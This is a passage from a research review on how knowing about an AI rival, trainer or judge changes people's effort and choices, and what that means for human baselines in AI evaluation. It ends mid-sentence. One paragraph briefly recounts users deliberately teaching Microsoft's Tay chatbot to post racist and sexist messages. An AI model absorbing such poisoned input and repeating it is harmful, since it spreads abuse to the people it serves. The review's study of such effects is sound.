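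People can speed up by working harder or by taking less care. *The dynamics of competition and decision-making* uses a statistical model to distinguish the two in a contest. The model estimates how efficiently people gather evidence for the right answer and how much evidence they wait for before deciding. As the deadline approached, participants became less cautious and decided faster. They put in more effort when they were ahead of their opponent, a result that fits the robot experiment better than the reasoning test. If the students who had lost to the agent became faster without making more mistakes, extra effort is the more likely explanation.

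The improvement appeared only among students who felt neither uneasy about the agent nor threatened by the comparison. "Such Science" reports that students who felt threatened were also more likely to believe that such systems could improve, and might therefore have expected to fall further behind. But the students answered the questionnaires after the second set of problems, so some may have felt threatened because they had just done badly.

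### Robots in place of people

Researchers have also kept the task the same and varied whether people worked with a robot or another person. *Individuals Expend More Effort to Compete Against Robots Than Humans* (Timmerman, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 48 people watched videos of a person and a robot either cooperating or competing. The participants then played a game with the agents they had watched, and put in more effort with the robots than with the humans. The difference was greatest when the videos had shown a competition. Participants' attitudes to the agents did not change. The sample is small, and because a human opponent can also affect effort, the result does not show whether people tried harder than they would have alone.

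Robots had the opposite effect as colleagues. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019) set up an assembly-line task for three workers. In some groups, they replaced one worker with a robot that performed as well as an average person. People in these groups did worse than people in all-human groups, especially when the group shared its earnings equally. The published version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), reports the same pattern and calls the machines algorithms. In another experiment, *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, workers paired with a robot took longer over their own tasks than the researchers had predicted.

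Corgnet and colleagues attribute the drop to feelings that people have towards human colleagues but not towards robots. When a group shares its earnings, anyone who slacks off costs the others money. People may avoid this because they care about their colleagues or because they don't want to be seen letting them down, and neither reason applies to a robot. When people keep what they earn individually, they may work harder to avoid earning less than a human colleague, but they don't envy a robot. Neither explanation depends on the robot competing with anyone.

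This makes it harder to interpret a fall in performance after an AI arrives in a workplace. Suppose a firm measures its staff in their usual teams, then again after replacing some of their colleagues with a machine. Their scores may fall because they miss working with other people, even if nobody is discouraged by the machine or treats it as a rival.

### What could explain the opposite results

A fast robot reduced people's chance of winning a prize, whereas the artificial agent's score in the reasoning test, as Such Science describes it, didn't affect anything the students could win, so they could treat it as a challenge without risk. The discouragement disappeared in the experiment where the robot's output helped people, which supports the view that the reduced chance of a prize had discouraged them. But if money were the only reason, the size of the prize should have mattered more than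 it did. People may also have disliked losing for its own sake.

The size of the machine's lead probably matters too. At its fastest, the robot scored more than twice as much as the average person. Matta, Edwards and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller lead in *Performance, cardioventilatory and perceptual responses to perceived opponent ability*, in which 12 trained cyclists rode for 20 minutes alone and then against virtual opponents. When told that the opponent was 2 per cent stronger than they had been in earlier races, the cyclists produced about 9 watts more than their solo average of 276 (95% confidence interval 1 to 17).

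Unlike the robot experiments, this one included a ride without an opponent, but that ride always came first, so some of the gain may be due to practice. The researchers had also told the cyclists that staying close to the opponent would improve their performance, and the opponent was not an AI. The cyclists' power was 7 watts higher against an opponent who matched their solo ride than it was alone, which is not clearly different from zero or from the result against the stronger opponent.

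Matta and colleagues cite other studies in which people did worse against an opponent who seemed superior. Perhaps people try harder against a rival who is slightly ahead and less hard against one who is far ahead. Kshirsagar and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results, which would hide such a pattern. Their data are public, so other researchers could check whether people did best when the robot was only slightly faster than them.

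Live competition may also have a different effect from news of a past result. People working beside the robot watched its score climb, and one of them found this "extremely nerve-racking". Students taking the reasoning test got their result during a break. Distraction is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because a fast robot did no harm to people who benefited from its output, even though they had a similar display and heard the same voice. The discouragement also passed quickly in the competitive experiment, where the robot's speed in one round made no detectable difference to human scores in the next, whereas news of a defeat by the artificial agent affected a whole second test.

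The effect of a threat to people's self-image is harder to isolate. Threat could account for the loss of effort in both cases, since a fast robot lowered people's confidence and the artificial agent did not motivate students who felt threatened. But in the competitive robot experiment, a fast robot also reduced people's chance of winning, which could also have made them work less. When the robot's output helped people, their confidence fell much less and the discouragement disappeared, which fits both explanations. A cleaner test would vary the threat without changing their chance of winning, for example by telling some participants that the machine's speed had nothing to do with intelligence.

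### Experiments with newer AI systems

More recent experiments replace the robot with an AI system, or with text that people believe an AI wrote, but they also change the task. In Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), *When AI Does the Work*, 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands rated the same three slogans for a public health campaign about drinking water. Some were told that a human professional had written the slogans, and others that an AI had. Those told that an AI had written them were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a relative reduction of about 13 per cent. Most of the effect came from the Dutch sample.

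This study measured whether people volunteered, not how well they performed, and nobody in it was competing with the AI. Its result is therefore more relevant to who agrees to take part in a human baseline than to how hard they then work. Nikolova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abel and Johnson that found the opposite, with people putting more effort into a follow-up reading task after seeing an AI label. Both findings may be right, because continuing a set task is different from offering a new idea.

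People may also find it hard to see an AI as a rival. Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026), in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, ran a six-month trial in which 280 people exercised alone, with a human partner or with a partner based on a language model. Human partners motivated people through comparison and accountability, while the AI gave steadier encouragement with less at stake. In earlier research that Silacci and colleagues cite, people dismissed a simulated partner's results as "just a number" unless the partner showed visible signs of effort. A participant in the robot experiment similarly described the opponent as "just a counter going up at a steady rate".

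*Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined nine studies and found that people enjoyed playing against a computer less than against a person, with a medium-to-large difference. Lower enjoyment could weaken rivalry, but the analysis does not measure effort or performance. How the machine is described can also matter. In the auction in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), the prospect of facing an optimising machine lowered bids, while a plain "AI" label had no detectable effect.

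Researchers repeating these contests online now have to make sure that participants do the work themselves. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight standard effort tasks from experimental economics and found that the models could solve most of them accurately at negligible cost. In an unsupervised study, someone who seems to be working harder against an AI may have handed the task to another AI. Kshirsagar and colleagues' participants had to move blocks by hand in a laboratory, which makes it much harder to hand off the task.

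## An auction that separates what people are told from whom they face

Participants in the letter-counting contest saw a forecast of the robot's score and then watched the robot reach it, so the experiment can't show which one they were responding to. Ferraz and Houf built an online auction that separates the two. In February and March 2026 they recruited 1,395 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They varied what participants read about their opponent to measure the information effect, and who or what the opponent actually was to measure the opponent effect.

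The auction tests how much a few words about an AI rival change people's behaviour when the rival stays the same. That is close to δ, but the auction, like the robot contest, can't measure δ itself because everyone knew they had an opponent.

### Why the bidding can pass the value of the prize

Two players compete for 100 points. Both bids start at zero, and either player can click at any time to raise their own bid to 5 points above the highest bid. Only the player who is behind can end the round, by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds. Both players then give up the points they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. If the final bids are 60 and 55, the winner gains 40 points and the other player loses 55.

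The economist Martin Shubik described a similar game, the dollar auction, in 1971. Suppose the bids stand at 100 and 95. The player on 95 can concede and lose 95 points, or bid 105 and lose only 5 if the other player gives up. If that player bids 105, the player on 100 has to choose between losing 100 and bidding 110, which would cut the loss to 10 if it ended the round.

A player who is one step behind needs another 10 points to take the lead. Let q be the chance that the other player then concedes. Even for someone who intends to stop after this one raise, it is worth, on average,

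100q − 10

points more than conceding at once. That is a gain whenever q is above 10 per cent, whether the bids stand at 20 points or 200, because the player has to pay the earlier bid either way. Two people who both reason like this can lose far more than the prize is worth.

Each pair played 30 rounds, and their points accumulated. Participants received a fixed £2.10 and a bonus of a penny for every 5 points they had at the end, so a prize was worth 20p. A negative balance cost them nothing, which gave anyone deep in debt little reason to hold back. The typical pair's average price (the winning bid) was 50 points, but 14.2 per cent of pairs averaged more than 100 and 3.8 per cent averaged 200 or more. Those few pairs would dominate a mean, so Ferraz and Houf analysed the median, as they had preregistered.

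### Crossing the description with the opponent

Participants faced another person or one of two AIs. Both AIs learned from about 104,000 decisions that 206 pairs of people had made in the same auction. One copied typical human play. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well, and participants read that it was "trained to play optimally". Both reproduced human response times so they would not bid faster than a person could.

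The table gives the number of pairs for each combination of description and opponent. Where a description names two possibilities, each was equally likely.

| What participants read | Faced a human | Faced the imitating AI | Faced the optimising AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| a human | 206 | – | – |
| an AI trained to imitate humans | – | 52 | – |
| an AI trained to play optimally | – | – | 55 |
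| a human or the imitating AI | 28 | 59 | – |
| a human or the optimising AI | 27 | – | 59 |
| the imitating AI or the optimising AI | – | 54 | 55 |
| a human or an AI | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| an AI | – | 55 | 53 |

The gaps exist because every description was true, so nobody who read that the opponent was a human could face an AI. In a 2019 experiment, Bonnefon, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues avoided such gaps by lying to some participants. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. According to Scientific American, nearly 700 online volunteers played against people or bots, and half of the time they were told truthfully which they faced. The bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. Lying allows every combination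 of description and opponent, but participants who suspect a lie may ignore the description.

In *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal*, Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015) varied what participants were told about their opponents without deceiving them. In sealed-bid auctions with 120 participants, some bid against people and others against computers that replayed bids people had made a week earlier, so only the description of the opponents differed. In auctions for the more valuable items, participants' heart rates before bidding were 3.9 per cent above their resting level against people and 1.8 per cent above it against computers. Their bids were only about half a unit lower against computers (standard error 0.9), for items worth 60 to 110 units, although a model that included heart rate put the difference at about 3 units. Each person made a single secret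 bid, so the bidding could not escalate.

Ferraz and Houf's design has gaps, but it still allows both kinds of comparison. Among people who read "a human or the optimising AI", some faced one and some the other, so only the opponent differs. Among people who faced the optimising AI, some had read a description of it and others had read only "an opponent", so only the description differs. A regression combines all such comparisons:

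median price = α + β × (actual opponent) + γ × (opponents mentioned)

Here α is the median price for people who read "an opponent" and faced a human. Each AI has its own β, which measures the opponent effect. Each of the four labels (human, imitating AI, optimising AI and plain "AI") has its own γ, which measures the information effect. A description that mentions two possibilities counts towards two of the γs.

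This assumes that a label changes the price by the same amount whoever the opponent is, and that an even chance of facing a human has the same effect as certainty. Neither assumption is obviously right, so the estimates are best read as averages over the combinations in the table.

### What changed the price

The median price in the reference group was 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.8 to 62.6). When the description mentioned a human, the median was 6.7 points higher, or 6.7 per cent of the prize (1.0 to 12.3). When it mentioned an AI trained to play optimally, the median was 8.8 points lower (1.8 to 15.8). The median was 15.5 points higher (5.9 to 25.1) with the human description than with the AI description, with the opponent held fixed.

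Facing either AI lowered the median price by 9.3 points (1.7 to 17.0 for the imitating AI, 3.0 to 15.6 for the optimising one). The regression puts the median price at 62.9 for people who knowingly faced a human and 38.1 for people who knowingly faced the optimising AI. A researcher who had run only those two groups might well attribute the whole difference of 24.8 points to the way the machine played, although 15.5 points of it came from the descriptions.

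The plain "AI" label had no detectable effect (−3.2 points, p = 0.28), and neither did the label for the imitating AI (+0.3, p = 0.93). But the p-value for the plain label implies a confidence interval from about −9 to +3, which includes a fall as large as the one for the optimising label. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the plain label has no effect, or that people respond to it differently from the optimising label.

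Ferraz and Houf also ran each treatment in a separate session, which is a weakness because any peculiarity of a session could look like an effect of its description. The group that read "a human" had to go first because the AIs learned from its decisions, and it supplied 206 of the 549 pairs whose description mentioned a human. The other sessions followed immediately, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

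The opponent effect is specific to these two AIs, and an AI built to cooperate could have had a very different effect. In the first round, the median price was about 75 points in pairs with an AI and 47 in human pairs, but by the third or fourth round it was lower in pairs with an AI. Some human pairs settled into a truce, taking turns to win at low prices. Both players finished with a positive balance in 14.9 per cent of human pairs but in only 5.1 per cent of pairs with an AI. Both had done so in only 28 of the 206 pairs that the AIs learned from, so the AIs had few examples of a truce to copy.

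Ferraz and Houf argue that the information effect should carry over better because it depends on the words, not the system they describe. That is probably true of other AIs described in the same words to similar people. But it may not hold over time, since the effect of "trained to play optimally" presumably depends on what people think such a machine can do.

### Which bids changed

Players bid when they are behind, but they can also raise when they are already ahead. Raising from the lead adds 5 points to a bid that is already winning, but it means the other player must bid more to catch up and may persuade them to give up. These raises were common, and made up slightly more than half of what the typical participant added to the price.

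The labels changed how often people raised their bids when they were already ahead. The typical participant in the reference group did so 1.2 times a round. Mentioning a human increased this by 0.6 (0.1 to 1.1), and mentioning the optimising AI reduced it by 0.7 (0.1 to 1.4). Neither label had a detectable effect on how often people responded when they were behind. This suggests that the labels affected how aggressively people bid when ahead more than how persistently they bid when behind. Ferraz and Houf had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result for prices.

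The opponent effect looks different at this level. Against the AIs, people raised their bids more often when they were already leading and responded less often to their opponent's bids, with no sign that they bid less overall. Part of the change may be mechanical, because the AIs took about 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 for human opponents, which gave people more time to click again. The lower prices seem to come from how the AIs bid. Because a price depends on both players, a researcher who wants a human baseline from a contest like this should record what the person did as well as how the contest ended.

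### What participants believed

The labels do not seem to have affected prices by changing people's minds about whether they faced a human or a machine. Mentioning a human raised prices even though most people ended up thinking they had played a machine, and prices fell when an optimising AI was mentioned, even though most people would have suspected a machine anyway. After the last round, participants guessed which they had faced and earned 15p if they were right. Where the opponent could have been human, 81 per cent of guesses were "AI", and the figure was 76 per cent among people who had actually faced a human. Among people who had read only "an opponent" and faced an AI, about 87 per cent identified it correctly.

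This makes it unlikely that beliefs about the opponent's identity explain the whole result, but it doesn't rule out some influence. The guess came after 30 rounds and may not match what people thought during the early ones. It was also a choice between two answers, so it wouldn't show if someone's estimate of the chance of a human opponent had risen from 5 per cent to 30.

Ferraz and Houf did not measure beliefs about how the opponent would play. Such beliefs seem to have mattered in an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. They had 72 students play a game in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. The more steps ahead a player expects the others to think, the lower the best choice, and if everyone reasons all the way through,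 they all choose zero.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. They did not see anyone's choices until the end, so they could not have reacted to how the models played. Those who chose zero against the models mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. Both models actually chose 50. Every student played against people first, so practice may explain some of the drop. But the description "trained to play optimally" could have the same effect in the auction by leading people to expect a rival who is hard to bluff.

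The guesses also affect how to read the reference group. Its members were told nothing about AI, but most people in their position assumed they were facing an AI. A researcher who leaves AI out of the instructions for an online study can't assume participants aren't thinking about it.

### From bids to human baselines

For human baselines, the most important result is that the wording of an instruction can change behaviour even when the task, incentives and rival stay the same. "Participants knew they were competing with an AI" is therefore too vague, and researchers should publish the exact words. Developers who follow the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* are already expected to describe the testing conditions for a human baseline and any differences from the AI's test, so they could include the wording there. Most benchmark reports leave out much simpler details, and only one of those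 that Kang and colleagues reviewed stated a time limit for its human participants.

The size of the effect does not carry over to human baselines, because a bid does not measure the quality of someone's work. An 8.8-point fall in the price is not an 8.8 per cent fall in performance, and it may reflect more sensible bidding. If a round closes at 50 with the loser on 45, the two players have paid 95 points for a prize of 100. At 55 and 50, they have paid 105 and lost money as a pair. Whether mentioning the optimising AI seems to have helped depends on the measure, though, because it also reduced the share of pairs in which both players finished with a positive balance by 4.6 percentage points (0.3 to 8.9).

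The effect may even run in the opposite direction for effort. People bid more in the auction when a human was mentioned, whereas Timmerman and colleagues found that people put more effort into a game against robots than against humans. The auction's participants were online volunteers who typically spent 17 minutes on the study and competed for 20p at a time. Employees whose jobs could depend on a comparison with an AI have much more at stake, and they may care about their reputation with colleagues, which the auction left out.

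## People who know an AI will learn from or judge their work

Participants in the auction had to think about how an AI might bid against them. Those in the studies below knew instead that an AI would learn from their choices or judge their work, or that an employer would see how much they relied on one. This is similar to knowing about an AI rival, but a rival mainly gives people a reason to try harder or give up, while an AI that learns from them or scores them gives them a reason to game it by trying to influence what it learns or what score they get. No one in these studies was told that researchers would compare them with an AI, so the results suggest which way δ might move but don't measure it.

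### Teaching an AI to be fair

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had participants respond to offers from other people and from an AI. Some participants read that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In five experiments, people changed their behaviour to make the AI fairer. Each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a release from the team's university, WashU.

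*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, describes one such experiment. Each of the 213 participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half were told that they were training an AI, which they would meet in a later session. This group accepted offers of $4 or more as often as the control group did, but rejected more of the lower ones. The difference, estimated from the test statistics, is roughly 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.6). In a second experiment, people training an AI that only others would meet behaved the same way, so they weren't just hoping for better offers themselves.

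Participants in the first experiment lost little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5 per cent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and about 0.6 cents on average. They might have rejected fewer unfair offers if more money had been at stake. The training group, unlike the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder that the AI was learning from them, so some of the difference between the groups could come from feeling watched.

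In the experiment, participants responded much the same to offers from an AI as to offers from people, although the difference was close to statistical significance in one of the two analyses (p = 0.051). Knowing that an AI would learn from them had a clearer effect. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people who thought they were playing the ultimatum game against an AI made more economically rational decisions, which is the opposite of giving up money to teach it fairness. Results from people who know they have an AI rival may therefore not predict how people behave when they know they are training one.

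People who had trained the AI still behaved differently when Treiman and colleagues invited participants back to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. The team interprets this as a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. Either way, a researcher who tested the same people first with the information and then without it might find no difference and wrongly conclude that δ was zero.

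A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, examined how calculating people were. Participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. Those who would make the later proposals themselves could have profited twice by accepting low offers, earning money immediately and teaching the AI to accept their own low offers later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. They were still gaming the training, because they were trying to influence what the AI learned, but they seem to have aimed for fairness rather than profit.

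Data collected this way would make people look less tolerant of unfair offers than they normally are. A model that accepted almost every offer would seem less humanlike than it is, and a model trained on the data would learn a stricter standard than people usually apply.

People can also teach an AI badly on purpose. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages. Treiman and colleagues cite the episode as a sign of what people may do when they can train an AI, but it had no comparison group and doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

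Employees who are asked to record their work so that an AI can learn to do it have a stronger motive to change how they work than anyone had in the ultimatum game. Those who fear for their jobs might leave out the shortcuts and judgement calls that make them good at the work. If their employer then used the recordings as the human baseline, it would understate human performance and exaggerate the AI's lead. Other employees might follow every rule in case a manager watched the recording, which would make them look slower and more careful than usual. The fourteen men at the Hawthorne plant who held down their output show that workers can act together to influence a measurement when their pay depends on it. Treiman's participants had no jobs at stake, so their choices don't show which of these responses would be more common.

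### Looking analytical for an AI

Job applicants have a more direct reason to adapt to an AI, because it may help decide whether they are hired. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants in total, which found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI is assessing them. They seem to assume that an AI values logic more than a human assessor would.

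One of the studies comes close to measuring an awareness effect, because it included a group who described how they approach tasks without any mention of an assessment. This group rated themselves 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking. People who expected a human assessor rated themselves 5.60, and people who expected an AI rated themselves 5.85. Expecting any assessment therefore accounts for 0.18 points, and expecting an AI instead of a human adds another 0.25. The total difference of 0.43 points is a medium-sized effect (0.45 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.60).

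Goergen and colleagues treat the first group's answers as an approximation of the truth. People may flatter themselves in any questionnaire, so 5.42 is better understood as how analytical people say they are when nothing depends on the answer. It is still the right reference for comparison with a model's answers. A model that rated itself 6.2 on the same scale would score 0.78 points above people who expected no assessment, but only 0.35 points above people who expected an AI assessor. The second comparison would make the model look more human.

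Participants answered again at least four days later, some with a different assessor. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 per cent would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That figure probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because some people would cross any cut-off between two sittings just by answering a little differently.

In four other studies, people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Their rankings helped decide who could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed and 26 if they all come last. In the first study, with 1,789 participants, the median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for people who expected a person. The effect was small (r = 0.11).

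The effect also depended on what people believed about the algorithm. When participants first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, they ranked the attributes much as people with a human assessor did. When they wrote down why it might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor. When participants in another study learned that an AI would do the early screening and a person would make the final decision, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

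The effect on a test of skill is harder to predict. A more analytical approach could raise scores on logic problems and lower them on tasks that reward intuition. In exploratory results, people who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less inclined to put in effort than people who expected a human. A baseline for creative writing might therefore fall if the writers knew an AI would mark their work.

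Accounts from real job applicants support the same conclusion, though more weakly. Goergen and colleagues cite reports of people taking classes on how to get past an AI hiring filter and editing their applications to "beat the bots". They also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played the assessment games of Equalture, a recruitment software company. The company had not said who or what would assess them, but most suspected an algorithm. Applicants who suspected one more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. The survey did not measure whether the adjustments changed anyone's score.

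### Working less hard for an AI

An AI judge can also affect how hard people work. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 Americans who had agreed to spend a few minutes helping a good cause without extra pay. Their task was to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Some learned that a group of people would evaluate the message, and others that an AI would. Some also learned that they would earn up to $1 depending on its score, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best. Because everyone had volunteered before hearing about the judge, the AI could not affect who took part.

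A separate panel of 1,000 people rated all the messages, regardless of which judge the writers had expected. The table gives the results before adjusting for the writers' characteristics.

| Judge and payment | Writing time (seconds) | Quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no performance pay | 294 | 56.7 |
| AI, no performance pay | 287 | 54.9 |
| People, performance pay | 336 | 57.4 |
| AI, performance pay | 313 | 56.6 |

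Volunteers with performance pay spent 23 seconds less on the message when they expected an AI judge (p = 0.09). For volunteers without performance pay, the difference was only 7 seconds, which could easily be chance. Quality fell by about 2 points in the group without performance pay when they expected an AI judge, but this result is also uncertain. Quality hardly changed in the group with performance pay.

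The effect was larger among people who cared less about the cause. Before the task, participants rated how much priority the government should give to food shortages. Without performance pay, those below the median spent 36 seconds less writing for an AI, and the quality of their messages fell by 3.5 points. With performance pay, they spent up to 40 seconds less. These were drops of 12 to 14 per cent in writing time. More committed volunteers showed no detectable change.

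Among volunteers without performance pay, the AI's effect on writing time differed by 57 seconds (standard error 22) between committed and less committed volunteers. This is the only group in which the difference is convincing. Abel and colleagues also call the difference significant among volunteers with performance pay, but the coefficient they rely on compares volunteers who had both performance pay and an AI judge with volunteers who had neither. When volunteers with performance pay are compared only with each other, the difference is about 26 seconds, which could be chance.

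The 3.5-point fall in quality is also surprisingly large. Across the whole experiment, an extra 162 seconds of writing went with a gain of only about 2 points, so 36 fewer seconds should have lowered quality by about half a point. The less committed volunteers may have concentrated less as well as stopping sooner, or the true fall may be smaller, since the confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 6.8 points.

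People may have put in less effort partly because they doubted the AI could tell a good message from a mediocre one, which would make writing a good one less worthwhile. On a scale from 0 to 10, volunteers without performance pay rated the AI 1.1 points lower than human judges for identifying the most effective messages. Among less committed volunteers, adjusting for this belief reduced the AI's effect on writing time from 41 to 31 seconds. Most of the effect therefore has some other cause, and the belief may not explain even the 10 seconds it seems to, because Abel and colleagues did not vary it experimentally.

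The researchers told one group of volunteers that the AI would assess how sympathetic, emotionally moving and relatable the messages were. These volunteers were more likely to expect personal stories to score well, but they did not write for longer or rate the AI as a better judge. In Goergen and colleagues' studies, by contrast, changing people's beliefs about an AI's criteria changed how they presented themselves. People may adapt their answers to what they think an AI rewards without trusting it enough to work harder.

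Researchers often use language models to mark open-ended answers from both people and other models. If human participants know this and put in less effort, δ is negative and the AI's lead looks too large. A model whose message scored 60 would lead the volunteers without performance pay by 3.3 points if they had expected human judges, and by 5.1 points if they had expected an AI. The risk may be greatest with online participants who have no interest in the subject, since the less committed volunteers responded most to expecting an AI judge.

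### Relying less on AI when an employer can see it

Some human baselines measure people working with an AI. Almog (*Barriers to AI Adoption*, 2025) tested whether people use an AI differently when a human judge can see how much they rely on it. He hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After choosing a category, workers saw an AI's recommendation and could keep their own answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

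The job paid $10, and a human resources specialist's scores would help decide who could repeat it for $20. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist was supposed to score them only on how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI.

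Workers whose reliance on the AI was private switched to its answer on 30.5 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for workers whose reliance was visible. Those workers also had lower final accuracy, at 76.4 per cent compared with 79.1 per cent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at spotting when the AI was wrong.

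This affects a "human with AI" baseline in two ways. The AI alone was 5.9 points more accurate than workers whose reliance on it was private and 8.6 points more accurate than those whose reliance was visible, so visibility makes people seem to reduce the AI's accuracy more. Visibility also makes the AI look less helpful. Workers got about 55 per cent of their first answers right, and the AI's advice raised this by 23.8 points when their reliance was private but by only 20.3 points when the specialist could see it. In an uplift study, the same response would lower the score of the group with the AI and leave the control group unchanged.

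Almog explains the loss with a simple model. Let p be a worker's confidence in their first answer and κ the AI's chance of being right. A worker who wants to be as accurate as possible switches whenever p is below κ. If the worker expects to lose marks for relying on the AI, the rule becomes

switch if p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for relying on the AI, measured in units of accuracy. With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.10, a worker who is 80 per cent sure keeps their own answer, although switching would give a better chance of being right. Accuracy also falls if the employer rewards reliance on the AI, because λ is then negative and people switch even when they have good reason to trust themselves.

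Workers had some reason to expect a penalty for relying on the AI, judging by how they scored each other. In a second job, some of those whose reliance had been visible scored profiles of fellow workers, and they earned more if they favoured people who then did well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.36 in the model. A worker who expected such scoring would switch only when less than about 49 per cent sure of their own answer.

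Workers also had reasons other than money for holding back. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 online participants did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also go over how much they had used the AI. Although this could not affect their earnings, they used the AI 10 per cent less and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In the Upwork experiment, some workers learned that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others whose reliance was visible.

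Whether 79.1 or 76.4 per cent is the better baseline depends on whether the employer will be able to see how often staff follow the AI. If so, 76.4 per cent may be more realistic. Otherwise, a study that tells participants it is logging every use of the AI could underestimate how well they would normally work with it.

Visible monitoring might also encourage people to hide their use of AI, which would contaminate a group that is supposed to work without it. Warnings may not prevent AI use. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people a chatbot to help them write opinion pieces and warned about half of them that detection software would scan the results. Both groups copied almost all of their text from the chatbot, though the sample was tiny and using the chatbot carried no penalty.

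## Doctors in test conditions and in the clinic

Almog's freelancers relied less on an AI when a specialist could see them doing it, and nothing else about their task changed. Comparisons of doctors with an AI change more than one thing, because the doctors usually work through old cases instead of treating patients and may also know that an AI is doing the same cases. Studies have shown that radiologists perform differently in a study than in their own clinic, but almost no studies have tested what knowing about an AI rival adds to that difference. The evidence here is therefore mostly about the effects of test conditions, which are easy to mistake for the effects of knowing about the AI.

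### How a reader study works

Many human baselines for medical AI come from reader studies. Researchers collect stored cases, such as scans, for which they know the right answer from a biopsy or later follow-up. Doctors review the cases without seeing the answers and record what they would do, but their decisions don't affect any patient's care. Their sensitivity is the share of diseased patients they flag, and their specificity is the share of healthy patients they don't flag. The doctors' average on these measures becomes the baseline for an AI that processes the same cases.

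In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), Molins, Macià and colleagues used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 30 women with confirmed cancer and 170 who were still free of it two years later. All 200 cases were read by 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms and by seven readers who did not. No AI took part, but a study with one could use the same design.

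Cancers made up 15 per cent of that set, far more than a screening clinic sees. Researchers include extra cancers on purpose, because a small random sample would have too few to estimate sensitivity. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, 200 mammograms picked at random will contain about one cancer.

### The laboratory effect

Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, tested whether radiologists perform as well in a laboratory study as they do at work. Nine experienced radiologists each rated a set of screening mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had read there. Both sets contained a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. The researchers compared the radiologists' study decisions about which women to call back for more tests with the original clinical decisions.

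On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another there (p < 0.01). The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation for either result, but they don't measure how large the differences were.

The sets that radiologists had read before provide the stronger evidence, because the same person judged the same images twice. Differences in skill or case difficulty can't explain a gap between the two readings. Memory probably can't either, since a radiologist who remembered a case should do better the second time. The comparison for the common set is weaker because other radiologists made the clinical decisions.

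The radiologists made their clinical decisions before the experiment, but in the laboratory they knew researchers were studying them. The laboratory effect therefore includes any Hawthorne effect. If being studied made the radiologists more careful, something else about the laboratory outweighed that.

An AI compared with the laboratory scores would look better than one compared with the clinical scores. Let L be performance in test conditions minus performance in the clinic, and let H now stand for what doctors would score in the clinic without knowing of any comparison. Then

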